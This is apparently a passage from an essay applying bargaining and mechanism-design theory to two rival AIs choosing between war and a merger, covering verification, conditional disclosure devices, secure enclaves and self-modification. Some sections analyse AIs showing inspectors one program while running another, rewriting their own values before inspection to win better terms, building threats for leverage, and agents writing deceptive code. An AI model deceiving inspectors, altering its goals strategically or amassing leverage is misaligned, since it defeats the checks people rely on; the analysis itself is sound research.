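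The table applies the rule to other odds, for a cluster that each AI values at 0 to 100 units. The third column shows the subsidy needed for an efficient merger if war destroys nothing. The last column shows how much of the cluster's value war would have to destroy for an efficient merger to be possible without a subsidy.

| A's chance of winning | Sum of squared claims | Subsidy needed | Destruction needed |
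|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | None | None |
| 60% | 0.52 | None | None |
| 70% | 0.58 | None | None |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.7 units | 1% |
| 90% | 0.82 | 7.7 units | 10% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 16.7 units | 18% |

Unequal odds of winning are therefore not much of an obstacle to an efficient merger if war is at all destructive. Even an AI that was certain to win could merge efficiently if it would lose a fifth of the cluster's value by fighting. But the AIs must agree on the odds. If each has private information about its strength, they also face the problem described earlier.

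### Matching claims to likely needs

Equal claims are no longer ideal if one AI is likely to value the cluster more than the other. In *What to Put on the Table*, Figueroa and Skreta (2007) show that efficient dissolution is possible if the partners place equal values on the asset at their critical types. Making these values equal requires giving a larger share to the partner who is more likely to have the highest value.

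Whether an efficient merger is possible can depend on whether the stronger AI is also the one that tends to value the cluster more. Suppose B's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while A's tends to be higher, with probability t² of being below t. If A has an 80% chance of winning a war, entry fees can raise 0.79, which covers the average bill of 0.75, so an efficient merger is possible. If B has the 80% chance instead, the fees can raise only 0.67, so it is not.

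A related result covers much more than a single cluster. Segal and Whinston (2011), as summarised by Figueroa and Skreta, showed that efficiency is possible whenever the fallback equals the average of the efficient outcomes. For a single cluster, this condition means that each AI is as likely to get it in a war as to be the one that values it more.

No type of AI refuses the merger, because an AI can always imitate its fallback. Suppose the AIs use the kind of payments d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proposed, set so that each AI's payments average zero over its possible types. An AI could ignore its true value and report a random one, drawn from the probabilities its rival assigns. It would then get the cluster exactly as often as in a war and pay nothing on average. Reporting honestly does at least as well as any other report, so it does at least as well as the fallback.

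This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with evenly spread values, an efficient merger gives each AI the cluster half the time, so only a war with 50-50 odds meets the condition. But an efficient merger is possible at any odds between 21-79 and 79-21.

### Several resources

Real mergers would involve many resources, some of which may be more useful together than apart. Two resources are *complements* if having both is worth more than the sum of their separate values, as when an AI needs both energy and metal to build anything. They are *substitutes* if having both is worth less than that sum, as when either of two energy sources would be almost enough. Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study a case with two parties and two assets, in which each party privately knows what each asset and the pair are worth to it.

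They compare *concentrated ownership*, where one party starts with both assets, with *dispersed ownership*, where each party starts with one.

| | One party owns both | Each party owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Impossible | Possible |
| Substitutes | Possible | Impossible |

"Possible" means that at least one probability distribution of the parties' values allows a mechanism that is efficient, Bayesian incentive-compatible, budget-balanced and voluntary at the interim stage, and "impossible" means that none does.

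A merger is most promising when the AIs separately own complements, resources that are worth more together than apart. Suppose A controls a region rich in energy and B controls one rich in metal. Each region alone is worth at most 10 to its owner, but the pair is worth between 20 and 30 to either AI, with every value in that range equally likely. The AIs can use the same auction as the business partners. An AI that values the pair at 26 bids 24, and if it wins, it gets both regions and pays the other AI 12. The winner is left with 14 and the loser with 12, so both do better than they could alone. In this example, neither AI ends up with less than 10, however much it values the pair.

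The example works because the gains are so large that even an AI that values its own region as highly as possible gets more by giving it up than by keeping it. Figueroa and Skreta prove their result for complements this strong, where the two assets together are likely to be worth more than the sum of their highest possible separate values. Weaker complements may not produce large enough gains for an efficient merger.

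If the same AI controls both complements, the problem again has the same structure as the sale of a piano. An efficient merger never splits the pair, so the owner either keeps both or sells both, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite argument applies.

An efficient merger is harder to achieve when the AIs own different resources that are substitutes for each other. A may own one energy source and B another, and each may prefer the other's. The least eager type of A values its own source as highly as possible and has no use for B's, and the reverse is true for B. The mechanism has to satisfy both types, but a second source adds less value for an AI than its first, so the gains are too small to satisfy both.

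Efficiency may be possible again if the AIs have divided claims to both sources. *Dissolving multi-partnerships efficiently* (2012) considers parties who each need only one of several different goods. An efficient mechanism exists if they all own equal shares of every good, but not if each owns a separate good. Two AIs might therefore be able to merge efficiently if their fallback is an even fight over two territories, but not if it is living peacefully in one each, because a better fallback gives each AI more reason to hold out.

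Substitutes with concentrated ownership are a narrow exception to the piano theorem. Figueroa and Skreta allow the pair to be worth less than one of the assets alone, because owning an asset may bring unavoidable costs, such as maintenance fees on a patent. In the example they use for their proof, a single asset can be worth up to 1, but the pair is never worth more than 0.1, so the owner is usually glad to give one away. They note that the result fails if owners can discard an asset at no cost. An AI can normally leave a star cluster unused, so this exception would matter only if the AI could neither abandon a resource nor stop maintaining or defending it.

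In the paper's model, lying cannot guarantee that a party keeps what it started with, because the efficient allocation depends on both reports. However highly A claims to value its energy source, B may report that it values the source even more. A can be certain of keeping the source only if it refuses the whole deal before sending a report.

The results change if the two assets are identical, such as two equal stores of the same fuel. If each party owns one, efficiency is possible for both complements and substitutes, though again not for all probabilities. A party can no longer claim to value its own asset highly and have no use for the other's, because both are worth the same to it, and the critical types move away from the extremes. If one party owns both, efficiency is impossible for complements and substitutes alike whenever the parties can't be sure in advance that a trade would benefit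 them.

Complementarity between goods can reduce the loss of value even where full efficiency is impossible. *Bilateral Trade with Multiunit Demand and Supply* finds that when a buyer and a seller trade several units of a good, the best mechanism achieves a larger share of the possible total value the more the units complement each other. If the units are substitutes, that share stays constant under some conditions on the probabilities.

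These models assume that each asset has an owner, but two AIs on the brink of war may each have a chance of winning everything. If the resources are complements, the successor will always devote them all to the same goal, so the AIs can treat them as a single cluster and apply the rule for business partners. If the AIs' values for all the resources together are evenly spread from zero upwards, they can merge efficiently as long as each has at least a 21% chance of winning the war.

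## Can the AIs escape by proving what they want and how strong they are?

All three impossibility theorems assume that a party can imitate any other type. The outcome depends only on the parties' claims, so the mechanism must treat a liar the same as an honest party that made the same claim.

Two AIs might not have to rely on each other's claims. If A could open its code, memory and weapons to inspection, B could check A's values and strength directly, and the theorems' proofs would fail because they assume A can lie without being caught. This helps only if an AI would want to prove its type and could do so.

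### Why silence can give a secret away

Suppose A's chance of winning a war against B is 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, all equally likely, and A can prove the true figure at no cost. B offers A a share of the prize equal to B's best estimate of that chance. If A always stayed silent, B would estimate 50%. But an A with an 80% chance would rather prove it and get 80%. B then knows that a silent A has at most a 60% chance, and lowers its estimate to 40%. Now an A with a 60% chance prefers to prove it, which lowers the estimate for a silent A to 30%, so an A with a 40% chance proves it too. Only an A with a 20% chance stays silent, so B can infer from silence that A's chance is 20%.

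Under a range of conditions, parties who can prove what they know act as if everyone already knew it. Economists call this *unravelling*. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces it to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

The argument fails if B can't tell whether a silent A is weak or has no way to prove its strength. It can also fail if proof takes a lot of resources, because a fairly strong A may then decide it isn't worth it.

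A party may also stay silent to protect its bargaining position. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where the party that receives the proof sets the terms and would use the proof to leave the other party with no more than its fallback. Suppose Peter values Erika's piano at 0.8 and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If she proves it is worth 0.3 to her, he offers 0.3 and she gains nothing. If she stays silent and her value could be anywhere between 0 and 1, his best offer is 0.4, and she gains 0.1. No seller can gain by proving her value to such a buyer, so he learns nothing from her silence.

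### A weak point that inspectors would find

DiGiovanni and Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, adapt a model of war to show how information can stay secret even when proving it would take no resources. The version below replaces their two countries with AIs and uses invented numbers.

A and B contest a prize worth 1, and war would cost each of them 0.1. A's strength is public. B is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance, and A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is strong. A makes one offer, and B accepts it or fights. A strong B expects 0.6 from war and a weak one expects 0.2. If A offers 0.6, B always accepts and A keeps 0.4. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts but a strong one fights, and A expects 0.65. So A offers 0.2, which leads to war whenever B is strong.

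A strong B might prevent the war by letting A inspect it. But B also has a weak point in one of two places, and A doesn't know which. A would gain 0.2 and B would lose 0.3 if A attacked the right place, but A would lose 0.3 if it attacked the wrong one. At even odds A would lose 0.05 on average, so it doesn't attack. Inspectors assessing B's strength would also find the weak point. A would then attack it whatever else happened, leaving a strong B with 0.3 instead of 0.6, so B refuses the inspection and fights.

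Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that the unravelling argument would work again if B could prove its strength without revealing the weak point. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what humans can.) But it may be hard to show one without the other, because an AI's strengths and weaknesses may lie in the same code.

*Conditional disclosure* is another solution. B opens itself to inspection only if A has already bound itself to leave the weak point alone and to give B 0.7 of the prize if B is strong and 0.2 if B is weak. There is then no war. A strong B gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, a weak B still gets 0.2, and A expects 0.675 instead of 0.65, so nobody is worse off.

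### The folk theorem

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure works in general. Their result is a *folk theorem*, the game theorists' name for a theorem that identifies all the payoffs that equilibria of a game can produce. It covers any number of parties. For two AIs, the game has these steps:

1. Each AI learns its own type. Both know how likely each combination of types is.
2. Each AI submits a *device*, which is a binding set of instructions, without knowing which device the other will submit.
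3. Each device reads the other and decides whether to disclose its owner's type. It can reveal the true type or nothing, but it can't reveal a false one.
4. Each device chooses its owner's action. It can use any type that the other device has disclosed, and a random signal that both receive, which lets the AIs hold lotteries.

Let μ be the policy that the AIs would like to carry out. It assigns an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, to each pair of true types. Let x_B(θ_B) be the payoff that a B of type θ_B expects from μ. This payoff is *interim individually rational* if A has a way of punishing B, called τ, such that for every type θ_B,

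x_B(θ_B) ≥ max_b E[U_B(τ(θ_A), b)].

Here b is B's response to the punishment, and the average is over A's possible types. B's utility can depend on both AIs' types as well as on what they do. In words, every type of B does at least as well under the agreement as it would by breaking it and then choosing its best response to the punishment. The same must hold for A.

A has to use the same punishment for every type of B, because a B that breaks the agreement may not have disclosed its type. B must also respond without knowing A's type, so A's device must disclose nothing to a B that rejects the agreement. If B knew where A was vulnerable, it could defend itself better or strike back. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that devices in earlier work by Peters and Szentes disclosed unconditionally, so the punisher could be exploited and fewer agreements were possible.

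The theorem is that a payoff can arise in equilibrium if and only if some policy produces it and it is interim individually rational for every party. To show that any such policy μ has an equilibrium, DiGiovanni and Clifton give every party a device with this instruction: *if the other device is the agreed one, disclose my type and carry out my part of μ; otherwise, disclose nothing and punish*.

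1. If both AIs submit the agreed devices, both disclose. Each device then knows both types, so together they can carry out μ.
2. If B submits any other device, A's device discloses nothing and punishes. The best B can then expect is the right-hand side of the inequality above, which is no more than it would have got from the agreement. So B doesn't switch, and neither does A.
3. The devices don't get stuck waiting for each other. A's device doesn't ask whether B will disclose, which might depend on whether A will. It only asks which device B has submitted.

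Bayesian incentive compatibility is missing from this proof. In the same notation, it would require that, for any other type r_B that B might claim,

E[U_B(μ(θ_A, θ_B))] ≥ E[U_B(μ(θ_A, r_B))].

Françoise Forges proved a similar folk theorem in 2013 for parties who can make conditional commitments but can't prove their types, and her theorem requires this condition. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's game, B may well envy the outcome for type r_B but can't get it, because the agreed device discloses B's true type. B can only avoid this disclosure by submitting a different device, which triggers the punishment.

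### What proof changes in the earlier examples

Suppose the piano is worth 0.3 to Erika and 0.5 to Peter. The best mechanism without verification lets them trade only if Peter values it at least 0.25 more than Erika does, so they miss a gain of 0.2. If each instead submits a device that proves its owner's value and trades at the midpoint of the two values when Peter's is higher, they trade at 0.4 and gain 0.1 each. If Erika submits a device that requires more without proof, Peter's device does not trade, and she gains nothing.

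With evenly spread values, these devices achieve the whole expected gain of 1/6 without a subsidy because they reduce the informational rents. Without verification, an efficient mechanism has to give a seller with a value of 0.3 an expected gain of at least 0.245 to keep her honest. With proof and a midpoint price, she expects half of that. Every other type of Erika and Peter also expects half as much, so their gains add up to what the trade creates instead of twice as much.

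Proof also ends the war between two strong AIs, leaving no pair of types with a reason to fight. In the earlier example, where war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, each strong AI expected to win 65% of the time, and the best deal without proof still led to war in a quarter of cases. If two strong AIs prove their strength, each learns that its chance of winning is only 50%. Each then expects 0.4 from war, so both do better by splitting the prize equally. A strong AI would beat a weak one 80% of the time, so they can split the prize 80-20, which gives both more than their war payoffs of 0.7 and 0.1.

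### Programs that read each other

The devices in the theorem work only if they match exactly. If B's device differed from the agreed one by a single harmless line, A's device would punish it. The earliest work on *program equilibrium* had the same weakness. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code. In one such game, the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else makes cooperation an equilibrium, but two such programs would defect against each other if they differed by even a comma.

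*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other rather than waiting forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If "both cooperate" were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove that both cooperate.

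DiGiovanni and Clifton build on a simpler idea from Caspar Oesterheld, whose program simulates the other player instead of searching for proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates unconditionally, and otherwise it does whatever the other program would do against it. When two such programs play each other, each simulation starts another inside it until one cooperates unconditionally. Each level above then copies the cooperation from the level below.

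Private information makes this harder, because an AI can't carry out its part of the agreement until it knows the other's type. DiGiovanni and Clifton's program therefore answers two questions, whether to disclose and how to act. It works roughly as follows:

1. A's program simulates B's program to see whether it would disclose its type and keep to the agreement.
2. B's simulated program simulates A's program for the same reason, and so on down.
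3. All programs at the same level of the simulation share a random number between 0 and 1. When it is below ε, they disclose without checking. When this happens at two successive levels, the simulation stops.
4. Each level sees that the level below has disclosed and cooperated, and does the same, up to the real decision.
5. If B's program would withhold its type or break the agreement, A's program almost always punishes it.

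The programs can't detect how deep in the simulation they are. If they could, B's program could cooperate whenever A was simulating it and then break the agreement when it ran for real.

This program tolerates differences in code, but the unconditional disclosure leaves a small opening for cheats. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that no party can expect to gain more than

δ = ū((1−ε)⁻² − 1)

by submitting a different program, where ū is the highest payoff that any party could get in the game. The term (1−ε)² is the probability that neither of the first two levels cooperates unconditionally. If ε = 0.01, δ is about 2% of the top payoff. In the cluster example, where an AI could get at most 100 points, that is 2 points.

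A smaller ε reduces the temptation but lengthens the simulation. The simulation ends only when the random number falls below ε at two successive levels, which takes (1+ε)/ε² levels on average.

| ε | Limit on the gain from cheating, as a share of the top payoff | Average depth of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 110 levels |
| 0.01 | 2% | 10,100 levels |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | About 1 million levels |

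The number of simulated programs can also grow exponentially with depth, unless the AIs store results and reuse them.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem's participation condition is weaker than a right to walk away. In the piano example the two are the same, because the worst Peter can do to Erika is refuse to trade, but rival AIs can do worse to each other. In the weak-point example, A could punish B by starting a war and also attacking one of the two possible weak points at random. The attack would lower A's expected payoff by 0.05 and B's by 0.15, which would leave a strong B with 0.45 instead of 0.6. An agreement that gave a strong B only 0.5 would therefore satisfy the condition, although B would do better in an ordinary war. The threat is credible even though the punishment also hurts A, because A can't override its device.

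Once the AIs have proved their types, they can also choose a fairer outcome, one that both like at least as much as the ordinary fallback, whatever their types are. Such agreements are efficient and voluntary, and they are also equilibria of DiGiovanni and Clifton's game. But the theorem doesn't favour them over agreements that rest on threats.

It also doesn't imply that the AIs will reach any efficient agreement. Erika and Peter could trade at any price between 0.3 and 0.5. If she programs her device for a price near the top of this range and he programs his for one near the bottom, the devices don't match and there is no sale. Both devices refusing every trade is also an equilibrium, because neither party can bring about a trade by switching only their own device.

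Some types would prefer to go without proof. A seller who places no value on the piano expects 0.28 from the best unverified mechanism but only 0.25 from the midpoint price with proof. When values are evenly spread, every seller with a value below about 0.15 does better without proof. Such a seller benefits because the buyer thinks she might be less willing to sell than she is, and proof would remove that doubt. She would hold out for a better price or for a negotiation without inspections.

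Clifton adds coordination failure to Fearon's causes of war. Conditional disclosure and binding devices deal with the causes Fearon identified, so Clifton concludes that AIs would fail to disclose conditionally only if they were unable to. AIs could still fail to coordinate by making incompatible demands. An AI might even submit a device that always fights if it expected its rival to punish conciliatory devices and spare aggressive ones, although Clifton considers this implausible.

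### Is the code on show the code that runs?

A device that reads its rival's code is useful only if that code controls the rival. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that this is hard to demonstrate. A could show B one program and run another. It could let B read the machine it is running on, but a more powerful copy with different instructions might be stored on a machine B doesn't know about. An AI might also change its values before the inspection to the ones it wants inspectors to find.

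Greater intelligence might not help, because it would make AIs better at forging evidence as well as at detecting forgeries. If the AIs built the successor together, both could check every component before handing over their resources, so neither would need to trust the other's old code to keep the agreement. But the terms would still depend on what the original AIs wanted and how strong they were, and checking the successor's code wouldn't show either.

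Existing hardware offers a partial solution. A *trusted execution environment*, or secure enclave, is a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes how an enclave can issue an *attestation*, a cryptographic proof that it is genuine and is running a particular program. It reports that running language models this way on recent Nvidia chips reduces performance by at most 7%. But it also lists successful attacks on enclaves, some of which infer secrets from the timing of computations or the pattern of memory use. Even a perfect attestation would cover only the program inside the enclave, so B would learn nothing from it about A's fleet or about copies of A elsewhere.

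### Negotiating in a sealed box

Sharing code may also let B read A's secrets before B discloses any of its own. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AIs could keep private information in a module separate from the code that governs their strategy. Alternatively, each AI could put a copy of itself in a sealed box. The copies would inspect each other fully and report only what the devices had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. In the weak-point example, A's copy would learn where B was vulnerable, but A would not.

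Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, analyse a commercial version of this box. (The title combines "NDA", a non-disclosure agreement, with "AI".) An investor can't evaluate an inventor's idea without seeing it, but could steal it after seeing it. In their model, the inventor therefore reveals nothing, and there is no deal. If both sides send AI agents into an enclave instead, the inventor's agent can reveal everything, because the enclave releases the idea and the payment together if the agents agree and deletes everything if they don't. An inventor who could earn 40% of the idea's value alone would get 70% of it in the deal, and the investor would get the rest.

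The agents don't have to be perfect, because a budget cap limits the loss if the investor's agent sometimes overpays. In one example without a cap, the investor would start to lose money overall when overpayments could reach 40% of the value of the best possible idea. A cap raised that threshold to 60%.

The security of the enclave is a more serious limit. Stephenson and colleagues suppose that five companies each hold part of the key to a secret, and that any three of them could combine their parts and steal it. They assume that three conspirators would have a 4.4% chance of getting caught, and that each would then lose business worth $7.5 billion. Theft would therefore pay if the secret were worth more than about $1 billion. They call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc. Stephenson and two of his colleagues also work for cryptocurrency or blockchain firms, which have an interest in such technology.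 The stakes would be far higher for two AIs dividing a galaxy, and lost revenue would not deter a conspirator who could gain control of the successor. The AIs would need an enclave that no one, including either of them, could break into, whatever resources they used.

The AIs would also have to recognise when they were in a secure box. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models can do this. They had ten models act as an inventor's agent and another model score how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. They ran each combination of model, invention and situation five times, with ten inventions and four situations, for 2,000 runs.

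| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation succeeds | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation fails | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim of security raised average disclosure by 0.142, and proof raised it by only another 0.023. The effect of proof varied widely between models. After a successful attestation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed much more (0.64 instead of 0.24), but three of the ten models revealed less, including GPT-4o, which revealed much less. All ten revealed less after a failed attestation. So the models responded to a warning, but many of them also trusted an unsupported claim, and few responded sensibly to proof.

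The enclave in the experiment was fictional, and the models' replies may have depended on more than how secure they thought it was. The models are also older than today's best. But in an earlier test by Bottazzi and Park, language models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate in an enclave, although secrecy should have made alliances easier.

### Can an AI read its rival's values?

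Even if an AI shows its genuine code, others may be unable to read its type from it. In the examples above, an AI's type is a few numbers that it can display, but a neural network has a very large number of parameters and no such list. Lin and colleagues call these parameters opaque to other agents, partly because different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. Current frontier models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, but this text can omit what led to a decision.

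Lin and colleagues propose that AIs write their strategies as ordinary computer programs, which other AIs can read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models understand such programs. They collected 239 programs for playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. From the source code alone, each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% of its predictions correct when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

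The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2, a language model, write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code during play, and after every ten-round game the agents could study the code and revise their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the last group often wrote code designed to mislead, but these agents did not substantially outperform their opponents.

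Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated how a population of these agents would evolve if the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceivers were both stable. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their score took over.

These results show that language models can often understand a short program they are given, but not that an AI could prove its values. The players knew each other's payoffs, so there was no private information to disclose, and the code shown was always the code that ran. A merger would also need accuracy far above 88%.

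An AI could write a short program to represent it in the negotiation, but its rival would still need evidence that the program reflected the AI's real values. DiGiovanni and Clifton believe the decision-making parts of their own program could be learned by neural networks. But according to Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, one of the few experiments on agents that learn while they can see each other's strategies found that the agents did not settle on cooperation.

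An AI may also be too complex to summarise. Clifton suggests that simulating what a vast AI civilisation would do in many hypothetical situations might be the only way to find out how willing it is to fight. The simulations could use a very large amount of resources, though possibly less than a war would.

An AI could save effort by proving only selected facts. A *zero-knowledge proof*, for example, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But Stephenson and colleagues point out that the other side has to know what to ask. They imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, but the product is an elephant. B might verify that A values cluster X at 70 points and never think to ask whether A would also give up resources to see B suffer. Proving even one fact can also reveal too much. During the Second World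 War, knowing that a nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped a rival programme. If A proved that it had a weapon that could destroy B's defences, B would know that such a weapon was possible and could start looking for it.

### Would they be able to do it in time?

Two AIs from different developers might have no common way to read and verify each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises this as an objection to methods that require agents to reveal their strategies or source code. DiGiovanni and Clifton agree that developers may need to coordinate in advance. Their simulation program reduces the problem because it can cooperate with programs that differ from it. Both sides still need a shared format for running each other's code, a source of random numbers that both trust, and an agreed policy to carry out.

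The obstacles are greatest early in the development of advanced AI. Clifton argues that AIs may be able to start destructive wars before they can inspect each other or design transparent successors. Even if they could build such successors, doing so might take so long that an AI that tried would fall behind its rivals. These pressures would matter less to the two mature superintelligences in the original value handshake story, which meet after each has taken over its own region of space.

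The AIs may also learn from the proofs that there is no deal to make. Clifton considers spiteful AIs, which value harm to their rival for its own sake, and AIs that would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept a settlement they dislike. Extreme cases seem unlikely, but milder spite would still reduce the range of agreements that both sides prefer to war. Training might produce spite by accident. If developers select the AIs that score highest relative to their opponents, an AI can do well by sacrificing some of its own score to lower its opponents' scores.

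The folk theorem assumes perfect disclosure and perfect commitment, but Clifton warns that a small improvement in either could increase the losses from conflict. For instance, an AI that became better at committing to threats might make more of them.

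## If reports can be checked, does it pay to change one's values or threats instead?

Inspectors can catch an AI that claims values it doesn't have. But an AI that can rewrite itself could adopt those values before the inspection, and the inspectors would then find nothing false.

In the two-good exchange, A gained by claiming a weight of 0.8 on good x when its true weight was 0.5. Suppose A instead changes its utility function so that the weight really is 0.8. B inspects A and confirms the figure, and the successor divides the goods at market prices. A gets 0.8 of x and 0.5 of y. By A's original values, this is worth 0.63 instead of 0.5, the same as A would have got by lying.

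The division is efficient by A's new values. Both AIs would now give up y for a little more x at the same rate, 2.5 to one, so no further trade would benefit both. By A's original values, A's rate is only 0.625 to one, and both could gain if A gave back some x for more y. An A that had only lied about its values could still propose that swap after the deal, but an A that has really changed no longer wants it, so in this respect the honest change is more wasteful than the lie.

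### The theorems return one step earlier

A rule for dividing resources between two inspected AIs maps their verified types to an outcome. If an AI can choose its type before the inspection, that choice works just like a report. The rule is then strategy-proof only if no AI can gain, as judged by its original values, from changing its type. Hurwicz's theorem therefore applies again, and any rule that is efficient and voluntary by the verified values will sometimes reward an AI for changing its type.

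In the piano example, changing values can remove the whole benefit of inspection. When Erika and Peter could prove their values and trade at the midpoint, they captured all of the possible gain. If each can privately change how much they value the piano before proving it, their adopted values play the same role as the sealed offers in the split-the-difference game. They again miss some trades that are worthwhile by their original values but not by their adopted ones, and on average they get 84% of the possible gain, as they did with sealed offers. By the revelation principle, no other voluntary rule could do better without a subsidy.

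This argument applies the theorems but isn't part of them. It assumes that an AI rewrites its values before the inspection, that the rewriting itself has no downside for the AI, and that inspectors look only at its present values.

### Would an AI change its own goals?

AI theorists usually expect an AI to protect its goals. A paperclip AI that considered switching to thumbtacks would ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and would normally keep the one it had. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that bargaining is an exception. (The thesis in the title holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, whatever the environment.)

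They give three conditions for an AI to change its utility function. The AI must expect to do better by its old utility function if it changes, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would not care how others treat it, so it would keep its goals.

The first condition can hold when other agents respond to an AI's goal itself. Otherwise, the AI could keep its old goal and adopt whatever behaviour serves it better. In one of their examples, two agents must split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. An agent that would suffer enormously from getting less than $80 will probably get $80, because its rival can see that it would refuse anything less. An agent that merely announced the same demand would have a reason to back down. If both agents change their goals in this way,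 both get nothing.

Miller and colleagues argue from thought experiments rather than a formal model, and say nobody should be confident about how an AI would change itself to negotiate better. Economists have studied the underlying idea more rigorously in people and firms.

### Toughness that the other side can see

An owner who wants a high price for a house may benefit from hiring an agent who hates selling cheaply. Economists call this *strategic delegation*, which means giving a decision to someone with different aims in order to influence how others respond. A developer that trains its AI to want more than the developer does is delegating in the same way, and an AI that rewrites itself delegates to its future self. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) traces the idea back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling in 1960.

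Heifetz and colleagues report that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of bias benefits the player who has it. They explain that a bias changes both the player's own behaviour and how others behave towards that player. An unbiased player is already choosing its best action, so a small departure from that action barely lowers its payoff. The resulting change in others' behaviour can affect its payoff much more.

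For example, suppose that in the split-the-difference game Erika bargains as if the piano were worth t more to her than it is. Peter can see t but not her actual value. In the new equilibrium he raises all his offers by t/4, and they trade only if he values the piano more than she does by at least d = 1/4 + 3t/4. Her expected gain, measured by her real values, is d(1−d)²/2, which is highest when d is 1/3 and t is 1/9. If she raised t further, she would lose more from missed sales than she gained from better prices. The table gives the results for evenly spread values.

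| Erika's toughness | Peter's toughness | Visible to the other side? | Erika's gain | Peter's gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84% |
| 0.11 | None | Yes | 0.074 | 0.049 | 74% |
| 0.11 | None | No | 0.066 | 0.051 | 70% |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.054 | 0.054 | 65% |

In the last row, each has chosen the best toughness given the other's. Both would be better off if neither had become tough.

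Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, studied a population in which people with different degrees of toughness meet at random to bargain and the more successful types become more common. For an important class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough. *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (2017) describes a similar trade-off in international conflict, where irrational toughness brings better bargains but also more wasteful fighting.

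In the table, toughness helps a player only when the other side can see it. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) finds the same in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. If the proposer can't see that a responder has committed to rejecting low offers, tough responders die out, because they lose money by rejecting offers and gain nothing in return. But the paper also finds that in a two-stage game in which both sides make demands, toughness survives even when it can't be seen, and can waste almost everything there is to divide.

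So the inspections that would stop AIs from lying could also give them a reason to become tough. It is less clear how good the inspections have to be. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007 that rare glimpses of an opponent's preferences can upset otherwise stable behaviour, provided each glimpse reveals them fully. Pardo (2017) shows in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that nearly uninformative signals don't have this effect, however often players receive them. An AI would therefore have little reason to change its values for an inspector who could barely read them.

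Dekel and his colleagues also found, as Heifetz and colleagues summarise it, that only efficient behaviour can be stable when players can see each other's preferences. The result allows for any preferences, including those of players who cooperate with their own kind and treat everyone else as before. If a population wastes resources, a small group of such players can do better than the rest and spread. This reasoning requires a large population and many encounters. Two AIs that merge once don't face such selection, and neither would get a second chance after a failed deal.

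### Building a threat

An AI can also get better merger terms without changing its values, by making war worse for its rival. LessWrong commenters debated this under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*. One proposed that if turning off a paperclip AI would destroy some amount of resources, it is better to merge with it and spend half that amount on paperclips. Another objected that the paperclip AI would then have a reason to make itself harder to turn off, which could start an arms race.

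An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive to build threats. Suppose A and B contest a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Each therefore expects 0.4 from war, so a merger saves 0.2 in total. If they share the saving equally, each gets 0.5. Now suppose A first spends 0.04 on a weapon that would add 0.2 to B's losses in a war. B then expects 0.2 from war, and the merger saves 0.4. With the saving still shared equally, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4. A never fires the weapon, but is 0.06 better off after subtracting what it spent.

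| | B builds nothing | B builds the weapon |
|---|---|---|
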